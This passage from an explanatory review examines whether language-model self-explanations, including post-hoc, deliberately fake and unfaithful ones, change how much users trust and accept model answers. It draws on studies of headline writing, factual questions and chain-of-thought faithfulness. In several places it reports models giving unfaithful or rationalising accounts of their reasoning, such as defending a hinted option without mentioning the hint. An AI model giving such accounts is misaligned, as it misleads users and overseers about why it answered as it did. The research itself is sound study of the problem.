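# Do fake or after-the-fact explanations keep users relying on language-model answers?

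## What makes an explanation post-hoc, fake or unfaithful

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, readily generate text that gives reasons for their answers. Such text is called a self-explanation, and it is often the only evidence available to people who cannot check the answer themselves. Experiments with users therefore test whether self-explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones or lead them to accept more of both. The word "explanation" covers several different things, so interpreting these experiments requires attention to terms.

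A headline-writing example shows the main difficulty. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write headlines for short article snippets. In one snippet, a woman describes unexpectedly becoming an ex-wife, admits to drunk texting, and assures readers in the same position that they will survive. Suppose a model proposes "How I Survived Becoming an Ex-Wife", with the explanation that it chose this headline because it combines the writer's candour with her reassurance.

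An editor can read that reason as a supporting argument, a case for why the headline is good. She can check that argument against the snippet, which is candid and reassuring, and see that the headline conveys both qualities. She can also read the reason as a process account, a report of how the model arrived at the headline. The snippet can't confirm or refute that account, because it is a claim about events inside the model.

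Either reading can be true while the other is false. The model may have produced "How I Survived" because that phrase opens many headlines in its training text. If so, the stated reason is a sound argument for the headline but a false account of how the model chose it. If the stated reason had instead been that the snippet ends on the word "survive", it might have been an accurate account but would still have been a poor argument for printing the headline.

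Researchers call an account of how a model reached its answer faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer, and unfaithful otherwise. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. In its example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge acts on grounds that played no part in the prediction.

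For many everyday purposes, people need the supporting argument. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, gives the example of a model that writes spreadsheet formulas. The user wants to know what the formula does, and an account of the model's internal workings would mostly distract them. For their experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) count any details that support the answer as an explanation, whether or not those details describe how the model reached it.

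### Before the answer or after it

A pre-hoc explanation comes before the answer in the model's output, and a post-hoc explanation comes after it. Sharma and colleagues obtained both kinds by prompting the model either for the explanation and then the headline or for the headline and then the explanation. Another prompt asked for the headline followed by "a completely fake explanation for how you chose to generate the headline". A fake explanation here is one that the model was told to make false as an account of its own reasoning.

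A fake explanation of this kind is false only about how the model produced its output. The headline may be excellent, and every remark about the snippet may be correct. A deceptive explanation, by contrast, argues for a false conclusion, as when a researcher has a model argue that an untrue statement is true. Explanations are also labeled "fake" based only on what the prompt asked for. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the ordinary explanations were faithful, so they are comparing explanations requested as honest with explanations requested as false.

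What the order of writing can and cannot settle follows from how these models generate text. A language model produces one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it computes each token from the prompt and all the tokens before it. Write *q* for the prompt, *a* for the answer and *e* for the explanation. The probability of the whole output then splits up differently in the two cases:

- post-hoc: P(*a*, *e* | *q*) = P(*a* | *q*) × P(*e* | *q*, *a*)
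- pre-hoc: P(*e*, *a* | *q*) = P(*e* | *q*) × P(*a* | *q*, *e*)

In the post-hoc formula, the term for the answer, P(*a* | *q*), does not include the explanation *e*. The answer is complete before the explanation begins, so the explanation cannot have caused it. But the request for an explanation is part of *q*, and Sarkar points out that a prompt that asks for reasons may well produce a different answer from one that does not.

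A post-hoc explanation can still be accurate, just as a witness can truthfully describe an accident afterward. Sarkar is more skeptical, arguing that a model explains an output by simply running again and predicting more text. If it has no access to facts about the earlier run, such as the parameters and internal activations involved, the new text cannot reflect them. He calls such texts "exoplanations", meaning statements that lie outside the thing they claim to explain.

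The weak point in Sarkar's argument is the "if". In the transformer design that nearly all current language models use, the computation of each new token draws on stored intermediate results from earlier tokens, so a model can still access traces of the computation behind its answer. Experiments are needed to show whether it uses them when it explains itself. An explanation can also be correct without drawing on those traces. Suppose a model labels a film review negative and cites the word "tedious". If deleting that word changes the label, the citation was right, however the model came to make it. Sharma and colleagues mention some evidence that self-explanations partly agree with older techniques that measure from outside the model which parts of an input mattered. Sarkar's argument is best read as showing that a post-hoc explanation is not guaranteed to be accurate, rather than that it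 is false.

Pre-hoc explanations can influence the answer, because the answer term in the second line, P(*a* | *q*, *e*), contains the explanation, but the formula doesn't guarantee that they do. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for answers that were in place before the written reasoning began. For five small models, of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, they trained a simple classifier to predict the final yes-or-no answer from the model's internal activations at the last token before the reasoning. On questions about whether a statement contains an anachronism, or whether a social act is acceptable, the classifier scored above 0.98 in every model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

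On logic puzzles it reached only 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning also helped most on these puzzles, raising the largest model's accuracy from 65 to 90 per cent. This suggests that the reasoning helps produce the answer when the model cannot answer immediately, and otherwise accompanies an answer that is largely settled. In a second test, which supports this interpretation, Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. The answer changed in at most a fifth of cases for 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task. The reasoning could still affect answers, though. In every model, reasoning with a planted mistake overturned more than half of the correct answers on anachronisms.

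Results from small models answering two-way questions are limited evidence, but there is a related result for reasoning models, which generate a long text, the reasoning trace, before they answer. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could detect from a model's activations its decision to call an external tool, sometimes before it had produced any of the trace. When they altered the activations to reverse the decision, the model often justified the new choice in its trace.

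Cox and colleagues call this "post-hoc reasoning", although the reasoning appears before the answer in the text and so counts as a pre-hoc explanation. An early decision does not by itself make an explanation unfaithful, since the explanation may still name the factors that settled the answer. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that the two do not always occur together. Unfaithful reasoning was more common on questions where the model leaned only weakly towards an answer, while answers that stayed the same with and without reasoning occurred mostly where it leaned strongly. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham and colleagues, 2023) had already found that the extent of early commitment varies widely from task to task.

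### Right and wrong answers, faithful and unfaithful accounts

Whether an answer is right and whether the account of it is faithful are separate matters. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that a model can give an incorrect answer and describe faithfully how it got there, and that a convincing explanation can leave out what actually drove the answer. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) deals with a common form of such omission, in which a prompt contains a hint towards one option and the model defends that option in its reasoning without acknowledging the hint. The four combinations look like this:

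| | Faithful account | Unfaithful account |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | A model multiplies two numbers in written steps, and its answer changes if someone changes a step. | A hint in the prompt points to the correct option. The model picks it and argues from the merits, with no mention of the hint. |
| **Wrong answer** | A model names Sydney as the capital of Australia and says that it went by the largest city, which is what it did. | Researchers push a model's activations towards "yes". It accepts an implausible sentence about sport and supports this with the claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. |

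The Messi case comes from Cox and colleagues. Without the interference, the same model stated a true premise and answered correctly. The Sydney case is invented, and it shows why a faithful account of a wrong answer is useful, since the reader can see the faulty rule and reject the answer. An unfaithful account of a right answer does no harm on that occasion, but it hides the model's dependence on hints, which may be wrong the next time.

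The two columns are the ends of a scale. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation simplifies the process it describes, so researchers will probably never find a strictly faithful one and should measure degrees of faithfulness instead. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who knew the model well enough to do that would not need one.

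An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its output by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random meaningful words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its output.

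Most user studies vary whether the answer is correct, but not whether the explanation is faithful. Kim and colleagues gave 308 participants a mixture of correct and incorrect answers, with and without explanations. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave each participant eight science and mathematics problems, four with a correct answer from the model and four with an incorrect one. Correctness is easier to study because researchers can check an answer against a key, whereas establishing what produced the answer takes experiments on the model. Findings about explanations of wrong answers therefore don't, by themselves, show how users respond to unfaithful explanations.

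A rare exception is *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), a study of computer science students and doctors that varied both how faithful explanations were and whether they agreed with what experts already believe. The students, who served as laypeople, trusted faithful explanations more, while the doctors put more trust in explanations that agreed with expert belief. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves to control their faithfulness, and they acknowledge that explanations from systems in real use may have different effects.

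### Trust, reliance and how to count them

These studies also measure different outcomes. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of how people deal with machines such as autopilots, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are exposed to its failures. Reliance is behaviour. With a language model, trust usually means a questionnaire rating, and reliance means that the user adopts or accepts the model's answer.

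Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own abilities also affect whether people rely on a system. People may reject an answer they can check even if they rate the chatbot highly, or accept one at the end of a long shift even if they distrust the chatbot. Questionnaire results therefore cannot replace a count of what people accepted.

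Lee and See name three kinds of information on which people base their trust in automation: its performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose for which it was designed. People also infer one from another. For instance, they may infer good performance from a process that seems suited to the task. An unfaithful explanation could raise trust in this way if users believe it describes the model's process and infer from that process that the model is competent.

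Reliance can go wrong in both directions. Lee and See mention the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and also paper-mill operators who refused to use automatic controllers. Accepting a wrong answer from a language model is overreliance. Four quantities, all of which Palod and colleagues report or allow a reader to calculate, keep the possible effects of an explanation apart:

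- acceptance rate for right answers = right answers accepted ÷ right answers shown
- acceptance rate for wrong answers = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown
- discrimination = acceptance rate for right answers − acceptance rate for wrong answers
- false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

Discrimination is zero for a user who accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and 100 percentage points for one who accepts every right answer and no wrong one. False trust is the chance that an answer the user has accepted is wrong. It depends heavily on the model's accuracy. If a user accepts 70 per cent of right answers and 50 per cent of wrong ones, false trust is 42 per cent with a model that is right half the time and 7 per cent with a model that is right nine times in ten. Palod and colleagues fixed the share of right answers at one half partly because even a user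 who accepts every answer from a nearly perfect model will seldom be wrong.

The measures can diverge. In an invented example, a model gives 100 answers, 50 right and 50 wrong, and users see them either alone or with an explanation.

| | Answer alone | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 30 of 50 (60%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 of 50 (40%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
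| Discrimination | 20 points | 20 points |
| False trust | 20 of 50 (40%) | 30 of 70 (43%) |
| Correct decisions (right accepted, wrong rejected) | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

With the explanation, users accept 20 more answers, and ten of those are wrong. They are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than they were without it. A study that measured only how often users accepted the model's answers would find a strong effect, while one that measured only correct decisions would find none.

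The number of correct decisions in the last row stays level only because half the model's answers are right. If the model were right 80 times in 100, the same acceptance rates would raise correct decisions from 60 to 72, because accepting more answers helps when most of them are right. Overreliance would still grow, from 8 wrong answers accepted to 12, and discrimination would still be 20 points. To interpret a finding that explanations improved people's decisions, readers therefore need to know how often the model was right in that experiment.

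## Ratings and rankings of genuine and fake explanations

The most direct comparison of genuine and fake explanations is the headline experiment that Sharma and colleagues ran at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. When the 99 participants rated one response at a time, they trusted headlines with fake explanations about as much as headlines with genuine ones. When the same participants ranked responses side by side, they put the fake explanations lower. In their abstract, Sharma and colleagues suggest that people "trust all model responses, including deceptive ones, equitably" as long as they see them in isolation.

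If that is right, a false account of a model's reasoning does not reduce reliance on the model among ordinary users, who seldom see two versions of the same reply. The experiment partly supports this conclusion, but less strongly than the wording implies.

### How the experiment worked

Participants took an online survey for a five-dollar gift card. They imagined they were star news reporters who had enlisted assistants to help with headlines. They first played a short game of matching headlines to topics, which served as an attention check. Each participant then saw an article snippet from a pool of 16. The researchers had removed snippets on subjects such as politics, which might have affected trust for other reasons. Participants then saw eleven responses to the snippet, one at a time and in random order.

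Nine of the eleven came from GPT-3.5 with different prompts. One was a headline with no explanation. The other eight covered four styles of explanation, each in two versions:

- pre-hoc
- post-hoc
- fake, with the explanation after the headline
- "cross-domain", in which the model first imagined what the same writer might produce in fields such as art or science, and then used those ideas for the real headline

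In one version of each style, the model received only the snippet. In the other, it also received five articles with their headlines, normally earlier pieces by the same writer, and had to refer to them in its explanation. Sharma and colleagues call these articles and headlines the user history.

For the tenth response, the researchers took a plain GPT-3.5 answer and put a sentence in front of it claiming that the model had thought deeply and considered many possibilities. The last was the headline that the original journalist wrote, and participants knew that some responses might come from a person. (This is the list in the appendix. The table in the main text has a plain headline written with user history in place of the journalist's.)

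Participants rated their agreement with three statements about each response, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): "This response makes sense", "This response actively helps me decide on a final headline" and "I trust this assistant". They then ranked the responses within each of three groups by trustworthiness, and repeated the procedure with a second snippet. Each person gave 66 ratings and six rankings in total, which took about half an hour, twice as long as the researchers had planned.

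### Level ratings and uneven rankings

Whatever the style of explanation, most participants agreed somewhat or strongly that the response made sense, that it was useful and that they trusted the assistant. The average rating was close to 4 out of 5. A regression found no significant difference between the styles in ratings of sense (p = 0.86), usefulness (p = 0.92) or trust (p = 0.60). Trust ratings varied a little more than the other two, and participants' own exposure to AI-generated text had a small effect on trust.

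The rankings came out quite differently.

| Group | Responses ranked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Without user history | Claim of deep thought, pre-hoc, post-hoc, fake | Pre-hoc and post-hoc level (p = 0.53), fake below both, claim of deep thought last |
| With user history | Pre-hoc, post-hoc, fake | Post-hoc first, pre-hoc second, fake last |
| Cross-domain | Pre-hoc and cross-domain, each with and without user history | Responses with history above those without; no significant difference between pre-hoc and cross-domain |

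In the first group, every difference except the one between pre-hoc and post-hoc had a p value of 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ or less. Such small p values can make people's preferences look stronger than they were. With two rankings from each of 99 people, a p value of that size corresponds to a randomly drawn rank for one style beating a randomly drawn rank for another roughly two times in three, which is a clear preference but far from unanimous.

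The p values also need some caution because Sharma and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, which assumes that the two sets of numbers are independent. One person's ranks are not independent, because someone who ranks the post-hoc explanation first cannot also rank the fake one first. A test for paired data would have suited the design better. Results this lopsided would probably still be significant with such a test, but the exact p values carry little information.

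The article's discussion claims more than its results support about the order of explanation and headline. It states that post-hoc explanations outranked the other types both with and without user history. But without history, participants did not reliably prefer either order (p = 0.53). With history, they did prefer the explanation that came after the headline. Some also listed "answer followed by justification" among the things that made a response trustworthy. The experiment therefore offers partial evidence that people like to read the answer first, and no evidence that they think less of an explanation for coming second.

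### What the level ratings leave open

A p value of 0.60 means that differences as large as the observed ones would often arise by chance if people trusted all the styles equally, but it does not show that they do. To show equality, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference to ignore and then check that the data rule out anything larger. Sharma and colleagues did not run such a test.

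By a rough calculation, the experiment makes it unlikely that a fake explanation lowers trust by half a point on this scale, but it could easily have missed a drop of a tenth of a point. Each style received 198 trust ratings. If ratings typically vary by about one point around their average, the margin of error on the difference between two styles is about 0.2 points either way. This treats the ratings as unrelated, and the margin would be narrower if it accounted for the same people rating every style.

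There are also signs that the ratings were not very sensitive. They did not clearly differ between fake and genuine explanations, or even between responses with an explanation and the headline alone. Yet Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, found that people reported more trust in an answer when it came with citations, a much smaller addition, even when the citations were random. Either explanations matter less for headlines than citations do for factual answers, or the headline survey was poor at detecting the difference. Participants had to judge 22 responses on the same three statements, and most of their answers fell near the top of the scale, which left little room for one style to score above another.

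The wording of the trust statement may have contributed, because "I trust this assistant" is about the assistant as a whole rather than the explanation on the screen. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, also treats trust as a broad impression of a system. A participant with a generally good opinion of chatbots could reasonably give the same answer to the trust statement every time, even if they noticed that some explanations were better than others.

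Each participant saw eleven replies to the same snippet in a row, and had already ranked three groups of replies by the second round, so they did not strictly judge each response in isolation. Someone who has just read a sensible reason for a headline can more easily notice that the next one is odd. This should have made differences between styles easier to find, which in one respect makes the similar ratings across styles more striking. However, people who answer the same questions repeatedly may settle into a habit. Giving each participant only one style and comparing the groups would show how people judge a fake explanation on its own.

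Finally, participants had nothing at stake. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their survey lacked the uncertainty that Lee and See's definition of trust requires, that the imagined newsroom had no personal meaning for participants, and that they measured trust only by asking about it. Participants did not have to choose a headline to publish, so the study did not measure how often they adopted the model's suggestion. There is also no correct headline, so the experiment cannot measure overreliance or discrimination between right and wrong answers.

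### What participants compared when they ranked

The rankings show that people preferred some responses to others, but it is less clear what they were reacting to. Sharma and colleagues infer that the faithfulness of an explanation affects trust, and that people may identify misleading replies when they can compare them. However, participants could not see the process inside GPT-3.5, so whatever led them to rank fake explanations lower must have been visible in the text.

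The cleanest comparison is between fake and post-hoc explanations, because both follow the headline. Pre-hoc explanations come before it, so they differ from fake ones in order as well as in the instruction to be false. The fake explanation did worse than the post-hoc one both with and without user history. The order of the text cannot account for this result, but several other differences could.

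The headlines themselves may have influenced the rankings. Each explanation style had its own prompt, and GPT-3.5 wrote a new headline in response to each. Participants who ranked a fake explanation below a genuine one were therefore comparing headlines as well as explanations, and may simply have liked one headline better. The researchers also scored the model's outputs with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the original human text, and noted that the scores seemed to follow the same pattern as the trust rankings. The differences in headline scores were mostly too small to be significant, but the similar pattern is what one would expect if headline quality had influenced the rankings.

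A separate test on research papers shows that asking for a fake explanation can coincide with a real change in the answer. When GPT-3.5 wrote titles for papers without user history, its ROUGE-1 score was 0.425 with a post-hoc explanation and 0.313 with a fake one. The answer came first in both cases, so any effect must have come from the instruction in the prompt. Part of the drop may have come from formatting errors, because the researchers extracted titles automatically from a fixed format and any reply that departed from it would have scored badly. GPT-4 showed hardly any difference (0.395 against 0.387). Still, it would have been safer to generate one headline and attach different explanations to it.

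Only the plain response and the one with the claim of deep thought seem to have shared a headline, since the researchers made the second by adding a sentence to the ordinary output. Participants never ranked these two against each other.

The fake explanations were at a further disadvantage when the prompt included user history. The prompt for genuine explanations contained the five earlier articles most similar to the snippet, while the prompt for fake ones contained randomly chosen articles and told the model to refer to them directly. Readers could see that these random articles had little to do with the snippet. Participants said that irrelevant information made a response less trustworthy, so they had good reason to mark these explanations down even if they didn't suspect that anyone had lied about the model's reasoning.

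The model had more freedom when it had no user history. Its instructions were to make up an explanation "that is different from the actual logic you followed to reach the answer". Suppose, to take an invented example, it wrote that it had chosen "How I Survived Becoming an Ex-Wife" because the letters in the title add up to a lucky number. Most editors would rank this below a remark about the writer's candour because it is a bad argument for the headline, even if the lucky number were the true cause. Testing whether people react to faithfulness requires faithful and unfaithful explanations that are equally convincing, which is why the earlier experiment with students and doctors used explanations that researchers had written by hand.

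The instruction also depends on the model being able to identify its "actual logic" and avoid it, which Sarkar's argument gives reason to doubt. The normal explanation may be unfaithful too, and the fake one could be accurate by chance. Sharma and colleagues varied the instruction, but not necessarily the faithfulness of the explanations. The rankings show that readers found explanations written under an instruction to be false, together with their headlines, less appealing.

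That finding offers little protection against the explanations that matter most in practice. A model that produces an unfaithful explanation in ordinary use has not been told to make it sound false. It writes the most fitting reason it can produce, so a reader comparing two such reasons will find both reasonable.

### An explanation against a claim of deep thought

Sharma and colleagues also conclude from the rankings that adding an explanation increases trust. In these rankings, the option without an explanation was the response that opened with the claim of deep thought, and even the fake explanation ranked above it. A plain headline, which is what most people would understand by "no explanation", was rated but was not in any ranking group.

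The claim of deep thought is a weak comparison for explanations, because several participants said they disliked it and that a statement that the assistant had "thought long and deeply" made a response less trustworthy. The ranking therefore shows that people prefer a reason to a claim of deep thought, but not whether they prefer a reason to no explanation at all. In comments at the end of the survey, some participants named the lack of an explanation as a reason for trust and others as a reason for distrust. The result is also mildly reassuring, because it suggests that a bare claim of careful reasoning does not satisfy people who can compare it with something better. Experiments with empty explanations address this more directly.

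### Why the same people can rate alike and rank apart

The two sets of results are compatible because participants can give two responses the same rating but must rank one above the other. Suppose a participant's trust on a five-point scale is 4.2 for the response with the post-hoc explanation and 3.8 for the one with the fake explanation. She rates both as 4, but when ranking them she has to put one first, and a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. If most participants lean slightly the same way, the rankings will show a highly significant difference and the ratings will show almost none.

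A ranking also doesn't show how much participants trusted the responses, since someone can rank a set of responses whether they trust all of them or none. In this experiment, the ratings suggest that participants found nearly all the responses acceptable, including those they later ranked lowest.

Seeing the responses together also gives readers a standard of comparison. A reader who sees only a vague explanation may not notice that it is vague, but the vagueness is plain next to a specific one. In that case, the difference in the rankings would reflect something participants noticed about the explanations, not just the ranking format. The data can't separate these two possibilities because the format and the presence of alternatives changed together. Asking participants to rate the responses with all of them on the screen would have helped.

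Sharma and colleagues argue that the ratings are closer to everyday use, since people normally see one reply at a time. This is reasonable, but rankings are common in language model development, where companies train models on people's choices between alternative outputs. If people also prefer explained answers in that setting, training could encourage models to give reasons, and it would reward reasons that readers find convincing whether or not they are faithful.

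### How well stated trust predicts behaviour

Both halves of the headline experiment rely on people's own reports of their trust. The standard warning against relying on such reports comes from *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020). Participants in that study looked at 24 pictures of plates of food and judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each. A simulated AI system gave recommendations that were right three times out of four.

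The system gave two kinds of explanation. Deductive explanations listed the main ingredients the system had recognised. Inductive explanations showed four other plates that the system classed as similar, from which participants had to draw their own conclusions. The 65 participants who received explanations saw one kind in each half of the session. Because each question had only two possible answers, we can work out from the reported accuracy how often participants followed the system.

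| | Ingredient list (deductive) | Similar plates (inductive) |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Share of participants who preferred it | 63% | 37% |
| Right recommendations accepted | 81% | 78% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 52% | 37% |
| Discrimination | 29 points | 41 points |

Participants preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more, but they were better at catching the system's mistakes when they saw the similar plates. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that participants went along with the recommendation because checking a list of ingredients took more effort than they wanted to spend. They repeated the experiment with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

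Trust in the two kinds of explanation differed by 0.24 points, which is near the limit of what the ratings in the headline experiment could have detected, yet there was a 15-point difference in how often people accepted wrong recommendations. A small gap in stated trust can therefore accompany a large gap in behaviour. The direct comparison agreed with the ratings, as 65 per cent of participants said they trusted the system with the ingredient lists more. Rankings may be more sensitive than ratings, but they can favour the explanation that does less to help people catch errors just as strongly.

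Buçinca and colleagues also found that people's preferences depended on the task. In a separate experiment, 183 participants predicted what the system would decide instead of judging the food themselves. They trusted the similar plates more (3.55 against 3.40), and 62 per cent preferred them, which reverses the result above. Predicting the system's decision forces people to study the explanations, whereas people making their own decisions can ignore them. When 11 further participants made their own decisions while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar plates, possibly because talking also made them pay attention. The headline survey was closer to the prediction task than to ordinary work because participants were asked to evaluate the assistants' credibility, so reporters on a deadline might judge the same explanations differently.

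Stated trust still matched behaviour to some extent. Across right and wrong recommendations, people followed the system they trusted more, the one with ingredient lists, about 74 per cent of the time, and the one with similar plates 68 per cent. Higher trust did not indicate that following the system was a good idea in that comparison, but trust and accuracy did rise together in another. Participants who saw explanations of either kind trusted the system more than those who saw only its recommendations (3.56 against 3.17), and they also answered more questions correctly (74 per cent against 68).

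Other studies support a moderate link between trust and reliance. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI help, people who reported more trust were more likely to follow the system's advice (r = 0.425). Differences in trust accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in how often people agreed with the system. People who trusted the system less used the underlying evidence more. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." If this is typical, a small rise in trust could do harm by reducing checking, even where people's ratings of an answer hardly change.

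The link between ratings and reliance can be closer when the advisers differ more obviously. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss reasoning problems with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer, which was sometimes false. In one experiment, the adviser was either a language model or another person, and participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. They followed the language models more often than the human advisers (83 per cent against 65) and rated them as more persuasive and more reliable. A good track record raised both the reliability ratings and the influence of the language models, but neither for the human advisers. However, participants gave these ratings at the end, when they knew how the advice had turned out and whether they had followed it, information that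 people rating an explanation for a headline don't have.

To find out whether trust leads to reliance, researchers need to ask about trust first and then observe the next decision. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a design in which participants make an initial decision, see the system's prediction and can then change their decision. The researchers compare how often participants switch with the trust they reported after the previous problem. A headline study could use this design by letting participants draft their own headline and recording whether they replaced it with the model's.

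Users' reliance on a system is also an unsafe guide to what they think of it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that reviews of the field warn against treating observed dependence on a system as a sign that it deserves trust. A record of a conversation doesn't show what the user privately thought of the advice.

### Later work on the same problem

No direct replication of the comparison between pre-hoc, post-hoc and fake explanations seems to have appeared by autumn 2026. The nearest later work studies related cues, such as citations. Ding and colleagues found that random citations raised trust, but that trust fell when participants checked the citations. A reader can open a cited source and find that it has nothing to do with the claim, but a well-written fake explanation of how the model chose its headline gives the reader nothing comparable to check.

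*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested written explanations of a forecasting system's predictions on five practical tasks. Earlier work had rated these explanations highly, but their quality did not make them useful for the tasks. Coherent explanations could reassure readers while the underlying model was failing. The readers, however, were language models standing in for people. The study describes its results as analogues of human behaviour and calls for validation with human participants, so it can suggest what to look for but cannot confirm what Sharma and colleagues found.

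The claim that people trust fake explanations as much as genuine ones currently rests mainly on one survey, in which the two were rated about equally. A reader who is shown only one fluent explanation would plausibly accept it without objection, because she would see nothing on the page to object to. Only experiments on acceptance can measure whether she then uses the answer.

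## How adding an explanation changes what people accept

Kim and colleagues ran the main experiment on whether explanations lead people to accept more answers. Participants accepted both right and wrong answers more often when they came with explanations, and rated the explanations of wrong answers as highly as those of right ones. The effect on the quality of their decisions is harder to judge because most people get these questions wrong.

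### Sixteen people thinking aloud

Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people answer three questions each with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One question was whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo. ChatGPT's first response was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants followed it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13, and they followed it in nine. Their average confidence in those nine wrong answers was 6.15 on a seven-point scale, slightly higher than for the right answers they accepted (5.97).

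In a second round, participants tried follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. Their final answer stayed the same in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in eight.

The interviews included too few people to estimate how often users over-rely on ChatGPT, but they show how participants interpreted its explanations. Nine of the 16 believed that its responses described, at least somewhat faithfully, how it reached its answers, especially when the responses gave steps or sources. Three firmly rejected that idea. One of them said that ChatGPT was trained to produce "answers that look like an explanation" because people find those useful.

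### Justifications written to order

In the main experiment, 308 people recruited online answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. With each question, they saw a response from "Theta", which the instructions described as a prototype similar to ChatGPT. The researchers had prepared all the responses beforehand. They varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with three clickable sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once. The researchers did not tell participants that half of Theta's answers were wrong, or whether their own answers were correct.

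The researchers got the explanations by asking GPT-4o why a given answer was correct. For each question, they did this once with the right answer and once with the wrong one. For the responses without an explanation, they kept only the answer.

The explanations were therefore justifications for answers the researchers had already chosen. The model had not reached those answers itself and had no process to describe, so the experiment tests only supporting arguments. The explanations of wrong answers also count as deceptive because they argue for false conclusions, although the prompt did not ask the model to mislead anyone. Kim and colleagues report that the texts were similar to what ChatGPT wrote when asked only the question. The similarity may be weaker for wrong answers, where the model may have had to argue against the answer it would otherwise have given.

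### More acceptance of right and wrong answers

The first two rows of this table come from Kim and colleagues, and the other two follow from them.

| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Discrimination (points) | −11.0 | −4.6 | +5.2 | +3.0 |
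| Correct decisions | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. The evidence is weak for wrong answers without sources, where reliance rose 4.6 points, with a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way if the responses are treated as unrelated. Averaged over responses with and without sources, the rise was 6.7 points with a margin of about 5, so the conclusion holds for the experiment as a whole.

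Their summary doesn't mention that the two increases differed in size. Without sources, an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 points and of wrong ones by 4.6. Discrimination between right and wrong answers therefore improved, although participants still accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. With sources, an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong ones by 8.7, so discrimination fell slightly. Both changes in discrimination are well within a margin of error of nine or ten points, so the experiment doesn't establish that explanations made people better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

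In one study, participants could not tell good explanations from bad ones by how well they seemed to justify the answer. Without sources, participants rated the justification at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Palod and colleagues tested reasoning traces alongside dual explanations, which are meant to help by giving the arguments for and against an answer.

Explanations also made participants less likely to ask follow-up questions. After each response, they could write a question for Theta. For right answers without sources, an explanation reduced the share who did so from 71.4 to 28.2 per cent. For wrong answers, where a question might have exposed the mistake, the share fell from 65.3 to 27.6 per cent. Theta never replied, so the experiment can't show how many errors the questions would have caught. In a sample of 200 questions, 17.5 per cent were requests for sources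 and only 3.5 per cent were about how Theta had arrived at its answer.

Part of the effect may come from how odd a bare answer looks. Twenty-eight participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and one said the lack of one made the answer "too hard to trust". Chatbots rarely reply with a single sentence, so the experiment may partly measure people's reluctance to accept unusually short answers.

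### Questions that most people get wrong

Discrimination was negative for bare answers because of how Kim and colleagues chose their questions. They wanted questions that people could not answer unaided, so they wrote 32 based on two children's books of surprising facts, tried them on 50 people, and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. One was whether gorillas have twice as many hairs per square inch as humans. The answer is no, but many people would guess yes. Theta's wrong answers to such questions therefore often matched what participants already thought.

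A simple model shows what this does to the figures. Suppose a participant follows Theta without question a share *r* of the time and otherwise goes by a hunch, which is right with probability *h*. Then:

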